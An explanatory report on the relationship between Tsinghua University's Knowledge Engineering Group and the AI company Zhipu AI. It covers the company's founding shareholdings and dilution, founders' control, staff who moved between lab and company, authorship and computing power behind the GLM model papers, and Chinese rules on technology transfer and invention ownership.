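# Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group and Zhipu AI: people, authorship and research flow

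## How did a Tsinghua research group give rise to Zhipu AI, and who owns the company?

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. It is known abroad as Z.ai, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology since January 8, 2026. The company was founded in 2019 and grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in Tsinghua University's Department of Computer Science and Technology. The company and the group still share people and write papers together on a family of models called GLM. Tsinghua also owns a small stake in the company through Huakong Technology, which holds and manages the shares the university receives when its research becomes a business.

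### From AMiner to language models

KEG made its name in an older branch of AI. Under Li Juanzi, its researchers worked on knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as a web of things and the relations between them), data mining, and social network analysis. In 2006 the group launched AMiner, which combined these interests in a system for searching and analyzing academic papers and their authors. AMiner collects publications, works out which of several researchers with the same name wrote each paper, and links co-authors, so users can look for experts as well as articles. It now belongs to Zhipu. The company's name also recalls this period, since "pu" is the last character of the Chinese term for a knowledge graph.

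Eight shareholders registered Zhipu AI on June 11, 2019, with capital of RMB10 million. Five were founders holding shares in their own names: Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Liu Debing, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng, all with a Tsinghua background. The largest shareholder was Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu controls. The other two were CAS Star, a venture investor, and Huakong Technology. In its listing-day release, *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (PR Newswire, 2026), the company described its founding as "a commercialization of technological achievements from Tsinghua University".

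In the *Summary* of its draft prospectus, Knowledge Atlas Technology traced its origin to the "bold idea" of pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. Its financing history suggests a more modest start. The company told investors that its valuation rose between its first two funding rounds, both agreed in 2021, because its early knowledge-graph products had begun to bring in steady revenue and its research team had started to train large language models. So Zhipu probably began as a business built on KEG's older work and turned to large language models about a year later.

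The company dates that change to 2020, when it began developing GLM, short for General Language Model. GLM began as a training method, published by academics, in which a model learns by filling in passages removed from a text. The company released a model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2021 and one with 130 billion in 2022.

Tang's slide deck *GLM*, presented under the names of KEG and a Tsinghua center for foundation models, includes a timeline of "self-developed" model designs. It starts in 2020 with GLM and the image generator CogView and continues through the 130-billion-parameter model and the chatbot ChatGLM to GLM-4 in January 2024. Most of those models also appear among Zhipu's milestones. Zhipu has credited KEG with leading the development of the GLM framework while calling the framework proprietary. Both statements can be true if the university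 transferred the rights to the company, or if the company's own staff did enough of the work to own the result. The public record of the 2019 transfer does not show which happened.

### What left the university in 2019

A Chinese university that wants to turn an invention into a business can sell the rights, license them, or exchange them for shares in a company. In an exchange, the university first identifies the patents or software, an appraiser then values them, and the company issues shares for that value. Finally, the university divides the shares between itself and the inventors. Under a 2016 national rule, at least half of the proceeds, including shares, must go to reward the researchers, according to *清华产业创新实践与探索* (Zhao, 2017), a presentation from Tsinghua's holding company.

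For Zhipu, only the last step of that chain is visible. Huakong Technology held 11.99% of the company at its founding. The prospectus's account of the founding contains no list of patents or software, no appraised value, and no statement of whether Huakong paid for its shares in cash or in rights. It also doesn't specify whether AMiner changed hands then or later. The shares were most likely exchanged for technology, because Huakong exists to hold shares acquired this way, but this is an inference.

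The shareholdings suggest that the university may have kept 30% of the shares issued for its technology and given the inventors the rest, which would comfortably satisfy the national rule. The five founders held 27.97% in their own names and Huakong held 11.99%. Of the combined 39.96%, Huakong had 30.0% and the founders 70.0%, a split so clean that it looks like the result of a formula. No public document confirms this. If it is right, and if all the founding shares were issued at face value, the technology went into the company at about RMB4 million, with RMB1.2 million of that on the university's side. The appraisal could have been higher, since any value above face value would go into the company's reserves and leave the percentages unchanged.

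Tsinghua has disclosed much more about another AI spin-off, Infinigence, than about Zhipu, which is older and far larger but has no comparable public account. Tsinghua University (2026) described how it transferred a method for speeding up the training and running of large models to Infinigence, which was founded in May 2023. The university counted more than 40 patent applications, over 20 of them granted. It licensed some of the patents for RMB3 million in December 2023 and exchanged the technology for shares at a value of RMB99.9 million in March 2025. Huakong also handled this transfer.

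The only appraisal of intellectual property in the prospectus is for a different deal. In Zhipu's first funding round, Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan received 5% of the enlarged capital in return for intellectual property valued at RMB20.37 million as of March 31, 2021. Zhiyuan is also the Chinese short name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute where Tsinghua researchers did some of their early work on large models. The intellectual property may well have come from BAAI, but the shared name is the only evidence here. The round valued Zhipu at RMB387 million before the new shares, less than two years after its founding. At that valuation, a stake of 11.99% would have been worth about RMB46 million.

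Zhipu has also bought a company with Tsinghua ties for cash. In September 2023, it agreed to pay nine sellers RMB73 million for about 95% of Beijing Lingxin Intelligent. The sellers included Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua computer scientist from outside KEG, and a shareholder with the English name Tsinghua Technology. Because Zhipu was buying an operating business, the deal is not evidence of the terms of 2019.

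### How the stakes shrank

Since 2021 investors have put about RMB8.4 billion into Zhipu in return for new shares, and each issue reduced the percentage owned by shareholders who did not take part. The Hong Kong listing reduced existing shareholders' percentages further. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 in January 2026 and announced on February 4 that the underwriters had used their option to take another 5.6 million at the same price.

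Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) set out the terms of the larger sale, in July. The company offered professional investors up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly fourteen times the listing price. Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) reported the day after completion that the company had sold all of them and raised HK$31.4 billion.

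| Date | Shares in issue | Huakong Technology | Founders' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019, founding | RMB10 million of capital | 11.99% | 77.35% |
| April 2025 | 362.2 million | not known | 36.96% |
| December 2025, before listing | 402.8 million | about 3.9% | 33.03% |
| January 2026, after listing | 440.2 million | 3.53% | 30.22% |
| February 2026, after the underwriters' option | 445.8 million | about 3.5% | 29.84% |
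| July 2026, after the share sale | 465.6 million | about 3.3% | about 28.6% |

The 2025 share counts are adjusted for the tenfold split that took effect at the listing. The 3.53% figure comes from the shareholder list in Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a data page whose entries for the other large holders agree with the company's filings. The "about" figures for Huakong are calculated from that percentage and assume that Huakong held the same number of shares throughout.

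Huakong's original 11.99% stake corresponds to roughly 12.0 million of today's shares, or 2.7% of the company after the listing. Its actual stake after the listing was 3.53%, or 15.5 million shares, so it must have gained some 3.5 million along the way. Tang Jie's personal holding also grew, from about 22.0 million to 26.8 million counted in today's shares, while Xu Bin's and Zhang Peng's did not change. A second exchange of Tsinghua technology for shares would explain this pattern, and so would ordinary purchases. The university's interest does not include two investment funds, Beijing Huakong and Qingdao Huakong, which together held about 2% before the listing. They share the Chinese name element, but a private individual, Zhang Yang, ultimately controls them.

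A share sale in Shanghai may dilute existing stakes further. Lee, in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*, reported a plan to raise up to 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board. According to GMT8 Press, the new shares would make up between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company. That would reduce Huakong's stake to between 3.1% and 3.3%. Shareholders approved the plan on June 22, 2026. Two weeks later, media articles claimed that the company had withdrawn a preparatory filing. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) denied this and said the compulsory pre-listing coaching was already complete.

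### What Tsinghua's stake is worth

Small percentages of Zhipu have become very valuable. On July 8, 2026, the last trading day before the company announced the share sale, the stock closed at HK$1,825. Huakong's 3.53% of 440.2 million shares is about 15.5 million shares, so:

15.54 million shares × HK$1,825 = about HK$28.4 billion

The same shares were worth HK$1.8 billion at the listing price six months earlier. Tang Jie's personal holding was worth HK$49 billion on that July day, much more than the university's.

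Huakong cannot sell its shares before January 2027, because Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for twelve months. Even then, it would probably have to accept less than the market price because it holds so many shares. Investors in the July sale got a 13% discount, and at the same discount Huakong's stake would fetch HK$24.7 billion. Zhipu has accumulated losses and has told investors that it does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future.

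### Who controls the company

The founders control Zhipu through a voting agreement dated April 5, 2023. In it, Liu, Tang, Li, Xu and Zhang, together with Beijing Lianpai and two vehicles that hold shares for employees, agreed to vote together for as long as any of them holds shares. Hong Kong's rules treat such a group as a single shareholder. After the July sale, the group had about 28.6% of the votes. The biggest outside investors after the listing were funds of the venture firm Legend Capital, which held 6.2%, the delivery company Meituan, with 3.9%, and the payments company Ant Group, with 3.7%.

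Liu, who chairs the board, has the most voting power in the group. His own shares and those he votes as general partner of Lianpai and both employee vehicles add up to 21.8% of the company. Tang has 5.8%, and Li has well under 1%.

In its prospectus, Knowledge Atlas Technology called the group's members "Controlling Shareholders", a term Hong Kong applies at 30% of the votes or more. The February share issue took them just below 30%, and in its July notice the company called them the "Single Largest Group of Shareholders" instead. The change probably makes little practical difference, because the remaining shares are spread across dozens of funds and companies and the public.

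Huakong is not a party to the agreement. Its stake of about 3.3% lets it vote, share in any dividends and eventually sell, but it cannot carry or block a decision alone. The company classed Huakong as an independent third party in the prospectus. Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose many of their transactions with "connected persons", including shareholders with 10% or more. Huakong's stake is too small to bring a research contract between Zhipu and Tsinghua under those rules.

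The university's financial interest in Zhipu is therefore separate from KEG's influence over the company. Li Juanzi, who leads KEG, is a non-executive director of Zhipu, and the founders' agreement requires her to vote her shares with Liu's.

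## Who works for both, and who has moved from the lab to the company?

Li Juanzi and Tang Jie hold senior posts at both Tsinghua and Zhipu. Two other founders, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, moved from the university to run the company. The younger researchers who built the models are harder to classify, because someone can be a student and a full-time Zhipu intern at the same time.

### Professors with posts at Zhipu

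Tang earned his doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua in 2006 and turned down a highly paid job to stay and teach, according to *挤爆了！智谱创始人唐杰清华开课首日座无虚席* (2026), from the technology news outlet Bianews. He led the team that built AMiner. He stayed at Tsinghua after co-founding Zhipu, and in September 2026 he was both a professor in the computer science department and Zhipu's chief scientist.

Tang has a lot of influence for someone without a board seat. In its prospectus, Zhipu listed him only as a co-founder, while it listed Li, Liu and Zhang Peng as directors. Caixin Global reported that, of the three leading founders, Tang handles technology, Zhang commercialization, and Liu capital operations. Tang also takes some part in fundraising. Between September 2024 and March 2025, he, Liu and the company signed five agreements for RMB830 million of convertible notes, which are loans that turn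 into shares.

Li's main job is at the university, where she leads KEG. She is also a non-executive director of Zhipu, so she oversees the company's managers but is not one herself. Simply Wall St lists her tenure as almost seven years, which goes back to the company's founding. The same page lists annual pay of RMB157 million for Liu and RMB68 million for Zhang Peng but gives no figure for Li. Her known financial interest is a 0.76% stake, which Simply Wall St values at US$419 million.

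The "Dr. Xu" among the controlling shareholders is Xu Bin, who held 0.18% of the company after the listing. Zhipu named him as a co-founder with no other position. His Tsinghua background and lack of a company job suggest that he stayed at the university.

In its December 2025 prospectus, Zhipu gave the title of chief scientist to Zhang Bo rather than Tang. Zhang is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences known for work on AI theory, pattern recognition and robotics. The title is unlikely to be a translation error, because Zhipu gave it to him in three separate parts of the prospectus: the account of the founding, the description of the business and the notes on who may not sell shares. In 2026, however, both Caixin Global and Bianews gave the title to Tang.

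Zhang Bo may have handed the title over after the listing, or the company may use it for both men. The prospectus is the better source for December 2025, because a company is legally responsible for what it tells investors there. Either way, their roles differ, since Zhipu presented Zhang Bo as one of its academic advisers, while Tang directs the research.

Zhang Bo also has a stake in the company as a limited partner in Liu's partnership, Beijing Lianpai, of which he originally held 2.65%. If that share has not changed, it corresponds to about 0.9 million Zhipu shares, worth HK$105 million at the listing price.

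### From KEG to the company's management

Zhang Peng joined KEG in 2005 after his master's degree, Caixin Global reported. He therefore spent about fourteen years around the lab before he co-founded Zhipu. He worked on AMiner and later on the GLM models, and he has published more than ten papers at leading conferences. According to Simply Wall St, he has been chief executive since Zhipu's founding. He became an executive director on March 26, 2025, the day Zhipu converted into a joint-stock company in preparation for its listing.

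Liu earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. Zhipu credits him with leading or taking part in more than thirty major research projects, some of them with the Ministry of Science and Technology. He is now an executive director and chairs the board. It is unclear when he and Zhang left their university jobs.

Both men therefore came to management from research and engineering. The company also includes a sixth founder, Wang Shaolan, in the team it describes as having "deep academic roots at Tsinghua University". Wang is not a party to the founders' voting agreement and, like Zhang Bo, invested through Lianpai.

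Zhang Peng was rewarded for running the company mostly with shares set aside for employees. After the listing, he owned only 0.09% of the company in his own name, but his interests in the two employee shareholding vehicles brought his total to about 9.9 million shares, or 2.3%. That is about three times Li's holding but much less than Tang's.

### Students, interns and employee shareholders

Zhipu had 883 employees on June 30, 2025, and 657 of them, or 74.4%, worked in research and development. The company told investors that core members of its team had experience at institutions such as Tsinghua, but it did not give numbers for each institution. No public source gives the number of KEG graduates who have joined Zhipu.

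The employee shareholdings show more clearly who builds the models. Zhipu's staff hold shares through two partnerships, Huihui and Zhideng, established on June 23, 2021. That August, Lianpai sold 8% of Zhipu to Huihui and 4% to Zhideng at face value, for a total of about RMB1.2 million. The participants receive only the economic benefits, while Liu casts all the votes.

| | Huihui | Zhideng |
|---|---|---|
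| Limited partners | 426 current and former employees | 25 current employees and consultants |
| Zhipu shares after listing | 39.5 million (8.97%) | 27.2 million (6.18%) |
| Liu Debing's interest | 30.33% | 39.01% |
| Zhang Peng's interest | 20.98% | 4.63% |
| Average value for each other partner at the listing price | about HK$5.3 million | about HK$74 million |

The averages assume that each partner's interest entitles them to the same proportion of the Zhipu shares.

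Sixteen of Zhideng's 25 limited partners are consultants, and Zhipu disclosed that all sixteen are full-time interns it engaged as algorithm experts. They write code, develop algorithms, and work on research and pre-training for vision-language models, which process both images and text. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, so these interns do some of the company's central work.

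Interns are usually students, so the sixteen are good evidence that people still enrolled at universities help build Zhipu's models and own part of the company. Eight employees besides Zhang share the same pool and may hold most of it, so the interns may have less than the average of HK$74 million, which would be an extraordinary amount for an intern. Many of the interns could be from KEG, given the company's history, but Zhipu's description of the partnership doesn't give their names or universities.

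Du Zhengxiao, who worked on the early GLM models at Tsinghua, was at Zhipu by the end of 2025. In its prospectus, the company named Dr. Du, an "algorithm expert", among the core research employees who hold interests in the employee partnerships. It is unclear when Du became an employee and whether that was before completing the doctorate. The dates when Zeng Aohan and Ding Ming, who also worked on early models at Tsinghua, became employees are unconfirmed.

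Zhipu runs joint research laboratories with universities around the world and uses them to find recruits, learn about the industry and raise its profile. Its prospectus listed as a risk that universities might stop cooperating on reasonable terms or decline to renew their agreements, which the company expected would hurt recruitment and brand awareness.

That warning does not mention KEG, and it seems too narrow in KEG's case. In describing its business, Zhipu said its partnership with the group brought "continuity and coherence" to its technology plans. If so, a break with KEG would disrupt research as well as hiring. The partnership also depends heavily on Tang and Li, and Zhipu told investors it has no insurance against the death of key people.

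### People who went elsewhere

Some of Tang's former students compete with Zhipu. The best-known is Yang Zhilin, who worked with Tang as a Tsinghua undergraduate and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot and one of Zhipu's main domestic rivals. The lab thus trains people for the wider Chinese AI industry, although its leaders have a stake in Zhipu.

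Huihui's limited partners include former Zhipu employees, so at least some people who left the company kept their interests in Huihui. The number of people who have left is not public, nor is the number of those who joined a rival. Zhipu has non-compete agreements with its executive officers and full-time employees, which probably discourage direct moves to competitors. It is unclear whether similar terms bind the interns, or professors such as Li who have no executive job.

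### Tang's two jobs in 2026

Tang kept both roles after Zhipu's listing. On January 10, 2026, two days after its shares began trading, the company and a Tsinghua laboratory jointly held a meeting called AGI-Next. The laboratory is a Beijing key laboratory, a designation for research centers that the city supports. Sina's *智谱创始人唐杰谈DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Tang spoke there as both a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's founder.

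In the remarks Sina reported, Tang discussed company strategy. He recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had stunned researchers and the industry with its model in early 2025. He had concluded that even very good work on chatbots might only bring Zhipu level with DeepSeek, perhaps with a more personal or emotional style of conversation. He thought chat was close to its limits as a research direction and that the remaining problems were mostly engineering. He saw the next step as letting people use AI to get something done.

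Zhipu therefore decided to combine coding, reasoning and the ability to act as an agent (to carry out a task over several steps) in a single model, GLM-4.5, which it released on July 28, 2025. Caixin Global also listed the shift from conversation to coding tools as one of the three main turning points in Zhipu's history. A Tsinghua professor explained why his company had changed course at a meeting that Tsinghua co-hosted.

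In July, Tang set the company's next research priorities in a letter to its staff. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), which drew on the Chinese outlet LatePost, appeared on July 13, a few days after Zhipu had announced its July share sale. Under the "Touch High" plan, research toward artificial general intelligence would come before short-term commercial goals. Tang listed four technical priorities:

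- tasks that take a model a long time to complete
- autonomous agent systems
- models that train themselves entirely
- "extreme safety governance"

For safety research, he singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions.

Two months later Tang was teaching again. The first session of his course "Advanced Machine Learning" filled a 112-seat room and left people standing, Bianews reported on September 17. Tang told the students that the contest over chatbots was largely finished and that the task for 2026 was to make models more intelligent. He had kept the course's name but redesigned its sixteen weeks around models that remember, improve themselves and complete long tasks.

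The assignments take students through nearly every stage of building a language model. Students write the basic components from scratch and train a small model with 0.1 billion parameters. They clean raw text for training data and measure how performance changes with scale to predict the results of larger training runs. They then compare several ways of refining a trained model, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Finally, they train an agent to do long tasks in an environment where a program can check the results. Tang warned of a heavy workload, apparently to persuade some students to drop out.

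Long tasks, agents and self-improvement are prominent in both the course and the letter, although the assignments that Bianews described include nothing on safety or interpretability. The overlap doesn't prove that Tang designed the course for Zhipu's benefit, since most leading AI companies are pursuing the same goals and a professor with no company might well teach the same material. But students who finish the course will have practiced the skills that Zhipu hires for, under the person who sets its research agenda.

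Tang has also taught entrepreneurship at Tsinghua. More than 500 students asked about his earlier training camp on AI and startups at the university's x-lab, and nearly 300 applied for its 50 places.

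## Who writes the GLM papers, and who supplies the computing power?

Researchers from Tsinghua and three other institutions published the GLM method in 2021, and none of them listed Zhipu as an affiliation. A year later, Zhipu provided the chips for GLM-130B, a much larger model. Most of its authors listed Tsinghua as their affiliation. Since 2024, the main GLM reports have listed Zhipu first and Tsinghua second, without showing which authors belong to which.

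### The authors of five papers

Five papers cover the history of the GLM family. Du, Qian and colleagues introduced the method in *GLM: General Language Model Pretraining with Autoregressive Blank Infilling* (2021). Zeng, Liu and colleagues applied it to a model with 130 billion parameters in *GLM-130B* (2022). Zeng, Xu and colleagues described the chatbots that followed, up to GLM-4, in *ChatGLM* (2024). The GLM-4.5 team's *GLM-4.5* (2025) and the GLM-5 team's *GLM-5* (2026) describe models for coding and long tasks.

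| Paper | Authors | Institutions, in the order given | Lead authors' affiliations | Credit for computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (2021) | 7 | Tsinghua, BAAI, MIT, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Du: Tsinghua and BAAI; Qian: MIT | None specified; thanks to BAAI for support |
| GLM-130B (2022) | 18 | Tsinghua, Zhipu | Zeng and Liu: Tsinghua, with part of the work done as Zhipu interns | Zhipu |
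| ChatGLM (2024) | 57 | Zhipu, Tsinghua | No lead authors; names in alphabetical order | None |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 170 | Zhipu, Tsinghua | Four technical leads, no individual affiliations | None |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 185 | Zhipu, Tsinghua | Seven technical leads, no individual affiliations | None |

The GLM-130B paper lists fifteen authors affiliated only with Tsinghua, two with Zhipu and one with both. At least four of the fifteen also had ties to Zhipu. Tang Jie had co-founded the company three years earlier, and a footnote discloses that Zeng Aohan, Liu Xiao and Du Zhengxiao did part of the work as Zhipu interns. An affiliation is the institution an author names as an employer or as the place where the work was done. It doesn't show how much the author contributed, who paid for the work or who owns the result.

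Six of the 2021 paper's seven authors listed Tsinghua as an affiliation, and five of those six also listed BAAI. The exception was Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI and was a corresponding author with Tang. The same caution applies here, because Zhipu already existed, dates its own work on GLM to 2020, and may have helped in some way that the title page doesn't show.

The GLM-130B paper lists who did what, which is better evidence than the affiliations. Zeng and Du wrote the model's code. Zeng and Liu, the project's student leaders, ran and monitored the training, and Tang led the whole project. The three authors who listed Zhipu as an affiliation had other roles. Zhang Peng, its chief executive, was a technical adviser, Xue Yufei worked on the demonstration and programming interface, and Tam Weng Lam helped test competing models. So the people who designed and trained GLM-130B were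 mostly Tsinghua students, some of whom were also interning at Zhipu.

This kind of analysis isn't possible for the later papers, because the GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 papers sort people into core contributors, contributors, technical leads and advisers without listing their tasks. Most of the names probably belong to company staff, since few university research groups have close to 170 members and Zhipu employs hundreds of researchers.

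Tsinghua's professors are now listed mainly as advisers. The GLM-5 paper lists six, including Tang, Li Juanzi and Xu Bin, who all belong to the founders' voting group. Another, Huang Minlie, was one of the sellers when Zhipu bought Lingxin in 2023. Tang was listed as project leader in 2022 and as an adviser by 2025, although he still directs Zhipu's research.

Only Tang and Du appear on all five papers. Only five of the 18 names on GLM-130B also appear on GLM-5. The team changed much less between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, with 21 of the 22 core contributors to GLM-4.5 also working on GLM-5, three of them as technical leads. GLM-4.5 marks 11 people as having left by the time the paper came out.

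### What later models kept of the GLM method

The original GLM method combined two older ways of training a language model. OpenAI trained its GPT models to predict each word from the words before it, which suits writing but ignores the words after it. Google trained BERT to guess hidden words from the text on both sides, so it was suited to understanding text rather than writing at length. Du, Qian and colleagues removed whole passages from text and trained a model to write them back one word at a time.

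In the sentence "The cat sat on the mat," the training program might replace "sat" and "the mat" with a single marker each, which hides how many words are missing. The program then chooses a random order for filling the gaps. If the second gap comes first, the model predicts "the" and then "mat" from the remaining words, then predicts "sat" with "the mat" already filled in. Each word has two position numbers, one for the gap's place in the sentence and one for the word's place within the gap.

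In the main version, the gaps averaged three tokens (words or pieces of words) and covered about 15% of the text. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, Du, Qian and colleagues' models scored on average 4.6 to 5.0 points higher than BERT models of the same size trained on the same text. Without the random order, the larger model's average fell from 77.0 to 68.5. Training on short gaps did not prepare the model to write long passages, so the researchers also trained versions on gaps that covered at least half of a document.

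Zeng, Liu and colleagues used gap-filling for 95% of GLM-130B's training tokens and tasks with instructions for the rest. In 70% of the gap-filling sequences, they kept only the beginning of a passage and had the model write everything after it. This is much like what a GPT model does, but GLM-130B could read the beginning in both directions.

GLM-4 still used the two position numbers in 2024, according to Zeng, Xu and colleagues. That suggests its training still included some gap-filling, but they did not describe the training objective.

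By 2025 little of the original method was left, and "GLM" is now mostly the name of a product line. In describing GLM-4.5's training, its developers mentioned filling gaps only for source code, and they cited a 2022 paper from outside the GLM project for the technique. They also switched to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the model's parameters. The GLM-5 team adopted a method from DeepSeek that reduces the computation needed to read long texts.

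Later GLM models use the weights, training lessons or software of earlier ones. ChatGLM-130B, which went online on March 14, 2023, was GLM-130B with further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Zeng, Xu and colleagues trained the second and third generations of the smaller ChatGLM models from scratch, but applied what they had learned about data and training. GLM-5 builds on slime, a software framework for reinforcement learning that the team had already used for GLM-4.5.

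### From a Tsinghua account to a company account

Early GLM models came out through THUDM, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub ("THU" stands for Tsinghua University). The 2021 and 2022 papers both link to it. In 2024, Zeng, Xu and colleagues still directed readers to THUDM for the open models, but to Zhipu's websites for the paid service and the chatbot.

While the models were under THUDM, people at both institutions presented them as their own or as joint work. Dong (2023), a KEG professor and one of the leaders of the GLM-130B team, labeled them "Tsinghua & Zhipu.AI GLMs" in a slide deck. Zhipu AI presented the same models at a public event in January 2024. In its slides, *智谱AI技术开放日*, the company counted more than 50,000 GitHub stars (roughly equivalent to "likes") for ChatGLM and 11 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

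Later that year, Tang gave an invited talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* (2024), at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract, he promised insights from "our" work on the model. He signed the slides "KEG, Tsinghua University" and linked to THUDM. He included GLM-4 among the models, although it was a commercial product whose weights were not public. An academic audience could easily have taken the work for a purely university project.

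Zhipu got its own GitHub account, zai-org, on July 27, 2025, according to *Z.ai*, an entry in a third-party directory of GitHub accounts. The date is plausible because Zhipu released GLM-4.5 the next day, and the model's team linked to the new account. *GLM-4 series*, a page in the Ecosyste.ms catalog of open software, shows that the code for GLM-4 was still under the THUDM account on April 18, 2025.

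Zhipu moved older projects to its new GitHub account, zai-org, rather than publishing new copies there. GLM-4 had 6,256 stars under THUDM in April and later had 6,767 under zai-org, whereas a new copy would have started at zero. ChatGLM-6B, the most popular of the early models, also moved, and GitHub now lists Z.ai as its owner, although its first version was released more than two years before the company account existed.

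The Tsinghua account still exists and now displays the name THUKEG. Its description mentions both Zhipu and KEG, while the company account's description mentions only Zhipu. The Tsinghua account still hosts the original GLM code and slime, so Zhipu's 2026 flagship depends on software from an account that the company shares with the university group.

### The chips behind GLM-130B

BAAI was the most important outside partner in the early work. It supported the 2021 paper, although Du, Qian and colleagues did not say whether it provided money, chips or something else. Its large-model project, WuDao, also supplied about four-fifths of the Chinese text for GLM-130B. Zeng, Liu and colleagues described WuDao's earlier 1.75-trillion-parameter model as one that "we built last year", but none of them gave BAAI as an affiliation in the GLM-130B paper.

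The GLM-130B project began at a KEG brainstorming meeting in December 2021, and finding enough chips was one of its main problems. Zeng, Liu and colleagues recalled that no organization was willing to pay for such a large project and let them give the result away. An unnamed sponsor provided a few chips for tests in January 2022. The first attempts had hardware failures and software bugs, which a Tsinghua parallel-computing group helped fix. In March the researchers were still short of chips and tried their code on several other systems, including Huawei's Ascend 910 and China's Sunway machines.

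Zhipu agreed to sponsor the computing on April 26. Training started on May 6 and ended on July 3. The researchers had access to 96 servers for 60 days, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which gives an upper limit on the computing power they could use:

96 servers × 8 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 1,105,920 chip-hours

The size of the model provides a check on this figure. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and GLM-130B trained on 400 billion tokens:

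6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = about 3.1 × 10²³ operations

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion such operations a second, and the researchers reported using 32.5% of that capacity. At that speed, the training needed about 855,000 chip-hours, or 77% of the time available. The remaining 23% could cover the week of tests before training and the time lost to the many hardware failures during it.

The price Zhipu paid is not public, but the size of the gift can be judged against the company's research spending. Zhipu reported in its prospectus that it spent RMB84.4 million on research and development in 2022. The run used 1.1 million chip-hours, so it would have cost that much only at a price of about RMB76 per chip-hour. At an illustrative price of RMB10, it would have cost RMB11 million, or 13% of the year's research spending, which would still have been a big commitment to a single model for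 a company of Zhipu's size. It is unclear whether Zhipu owned or rented the servers, or whether it counted their cost as research spending.

Zhipu also sent a team to help evaluate GLM-130B and build a demonstration website. In return, it got the basis for its first large chatbot, ChatGLM-130B. Anyone could download GLM-130B, but few others had worked so closely with its developers. The sponsorship looks more like paying for research the company could use than like charity.

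Public money also supported the early work. The 2021 and 2022 papers acknowledge the same grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and GLM-130B acknowledges a second one. None of the three later papers acknowledges a research grant.

### Computing power since 2022

Later models needed far more computing power. The same rule of thumb, counting only the parameters that a model uses for each token, gives a rough comparison:

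| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations compared with GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | about 14 times |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | about 22 times |

These figures leave out reinforcement learning, failed runs and smaller experiments, so the real totals were higher. GLM-5 would have needed almost 19 million chip-hours on the 2022 machines at the same efficiency. KEG had trouble finding enough chips for GLM-130B, and it very probably could not have supplied enough for a project this size. Zhipu almost certainly arranged the computing power for both later models.

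The acknowledgements give few details about who supplied the computing power. The GLM-4.5 team thanked six Chinese cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, for their support, which could have been computing power, money, office space or customers. The GLM-5 team thanked 21 companies and cloud services that run the finished model for users, among them Infinigence, the other Tsinghua spin-off. The team also adapted GLM-5 to run on seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, but did not say which chips it had used for training.

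It is unclear whether Zhipu also pays for KEG's separate academic research. Some of that research needs a lot of computing power, including T1 and AgentRL, two reinforcement-learning projects on the THUKEG account. Zhipu rents computing power from other companies, so any chips it provides to KEG may belong to someone else.

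## Where does the university's work end and the company's begin?

Zhipu owns most of what it develops with universities, according to the contract terms it described to investors. But some of the people doing the work also have duties to Tsinghua, and the agreements between the two institutions are not public. Ownership doesn't determine who deserves scientific credit, how professors should treat students who work for the company, or who is responsible for a model's safety.

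### What the rules allow

China encourages professors to start companies. Since a 2015 revision of its law on turning research into products, universities can transfer inventions to companies without getting government approval each time. If a university negotiates the price privately, it must announce the invention's name and the proposed price within the university. Researchers may not keep the university's inventions or the related data for themselves.

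National guidance from 2016 and 2017 allows academics to work part-time for a company, or start one while keeping their university post, if they fulfill their duties and the university consents. The university is supposed to announce these arrangements to its staff, and academics are supposed to report any shares and dividends they receive. Academics may also leave for up to three years to run a start-up and then return. Tang and Li, who hold posts at both institutions, therefore have a kind of arrangement that the government promotes.

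Each university sets its own detailed terms. Tsinghua's 2015 rules reportedly give inventors 70% of the shares from a technology transfer and divide the rest between the university and the department. Zhipu's founders and Huakong had the same 70–30 split in 2019, but this doesn't prove that the founding shares came from such a transfer. It is unclear what limits Tsinghua has placed on Tang's and Li's outside work. Most of the required disclosure happens inside the university, so outsiders can't easily check whether anyone followed the rules.

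### Who owns an invention

Under China's Patent Law, an employer owns an invention that an employee makes as part of the job or mainly with the employer's resources, including money, equipment and unpublished technical information. The rule also applies to temporary employers, and it covers inventions related to a former job for one year after the employee leaves. If the employer's claim is based only on the use of its resources, the employer and inventor can agree on a different owner.

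Two employers can claim the same invention. Suppose Tang devised a training method for a Tsinghua research project and tested it on chips that Zhipu paid for. Tsinghua could claim the method because it assigned the work, and Zhipu could because it supplied the resources.

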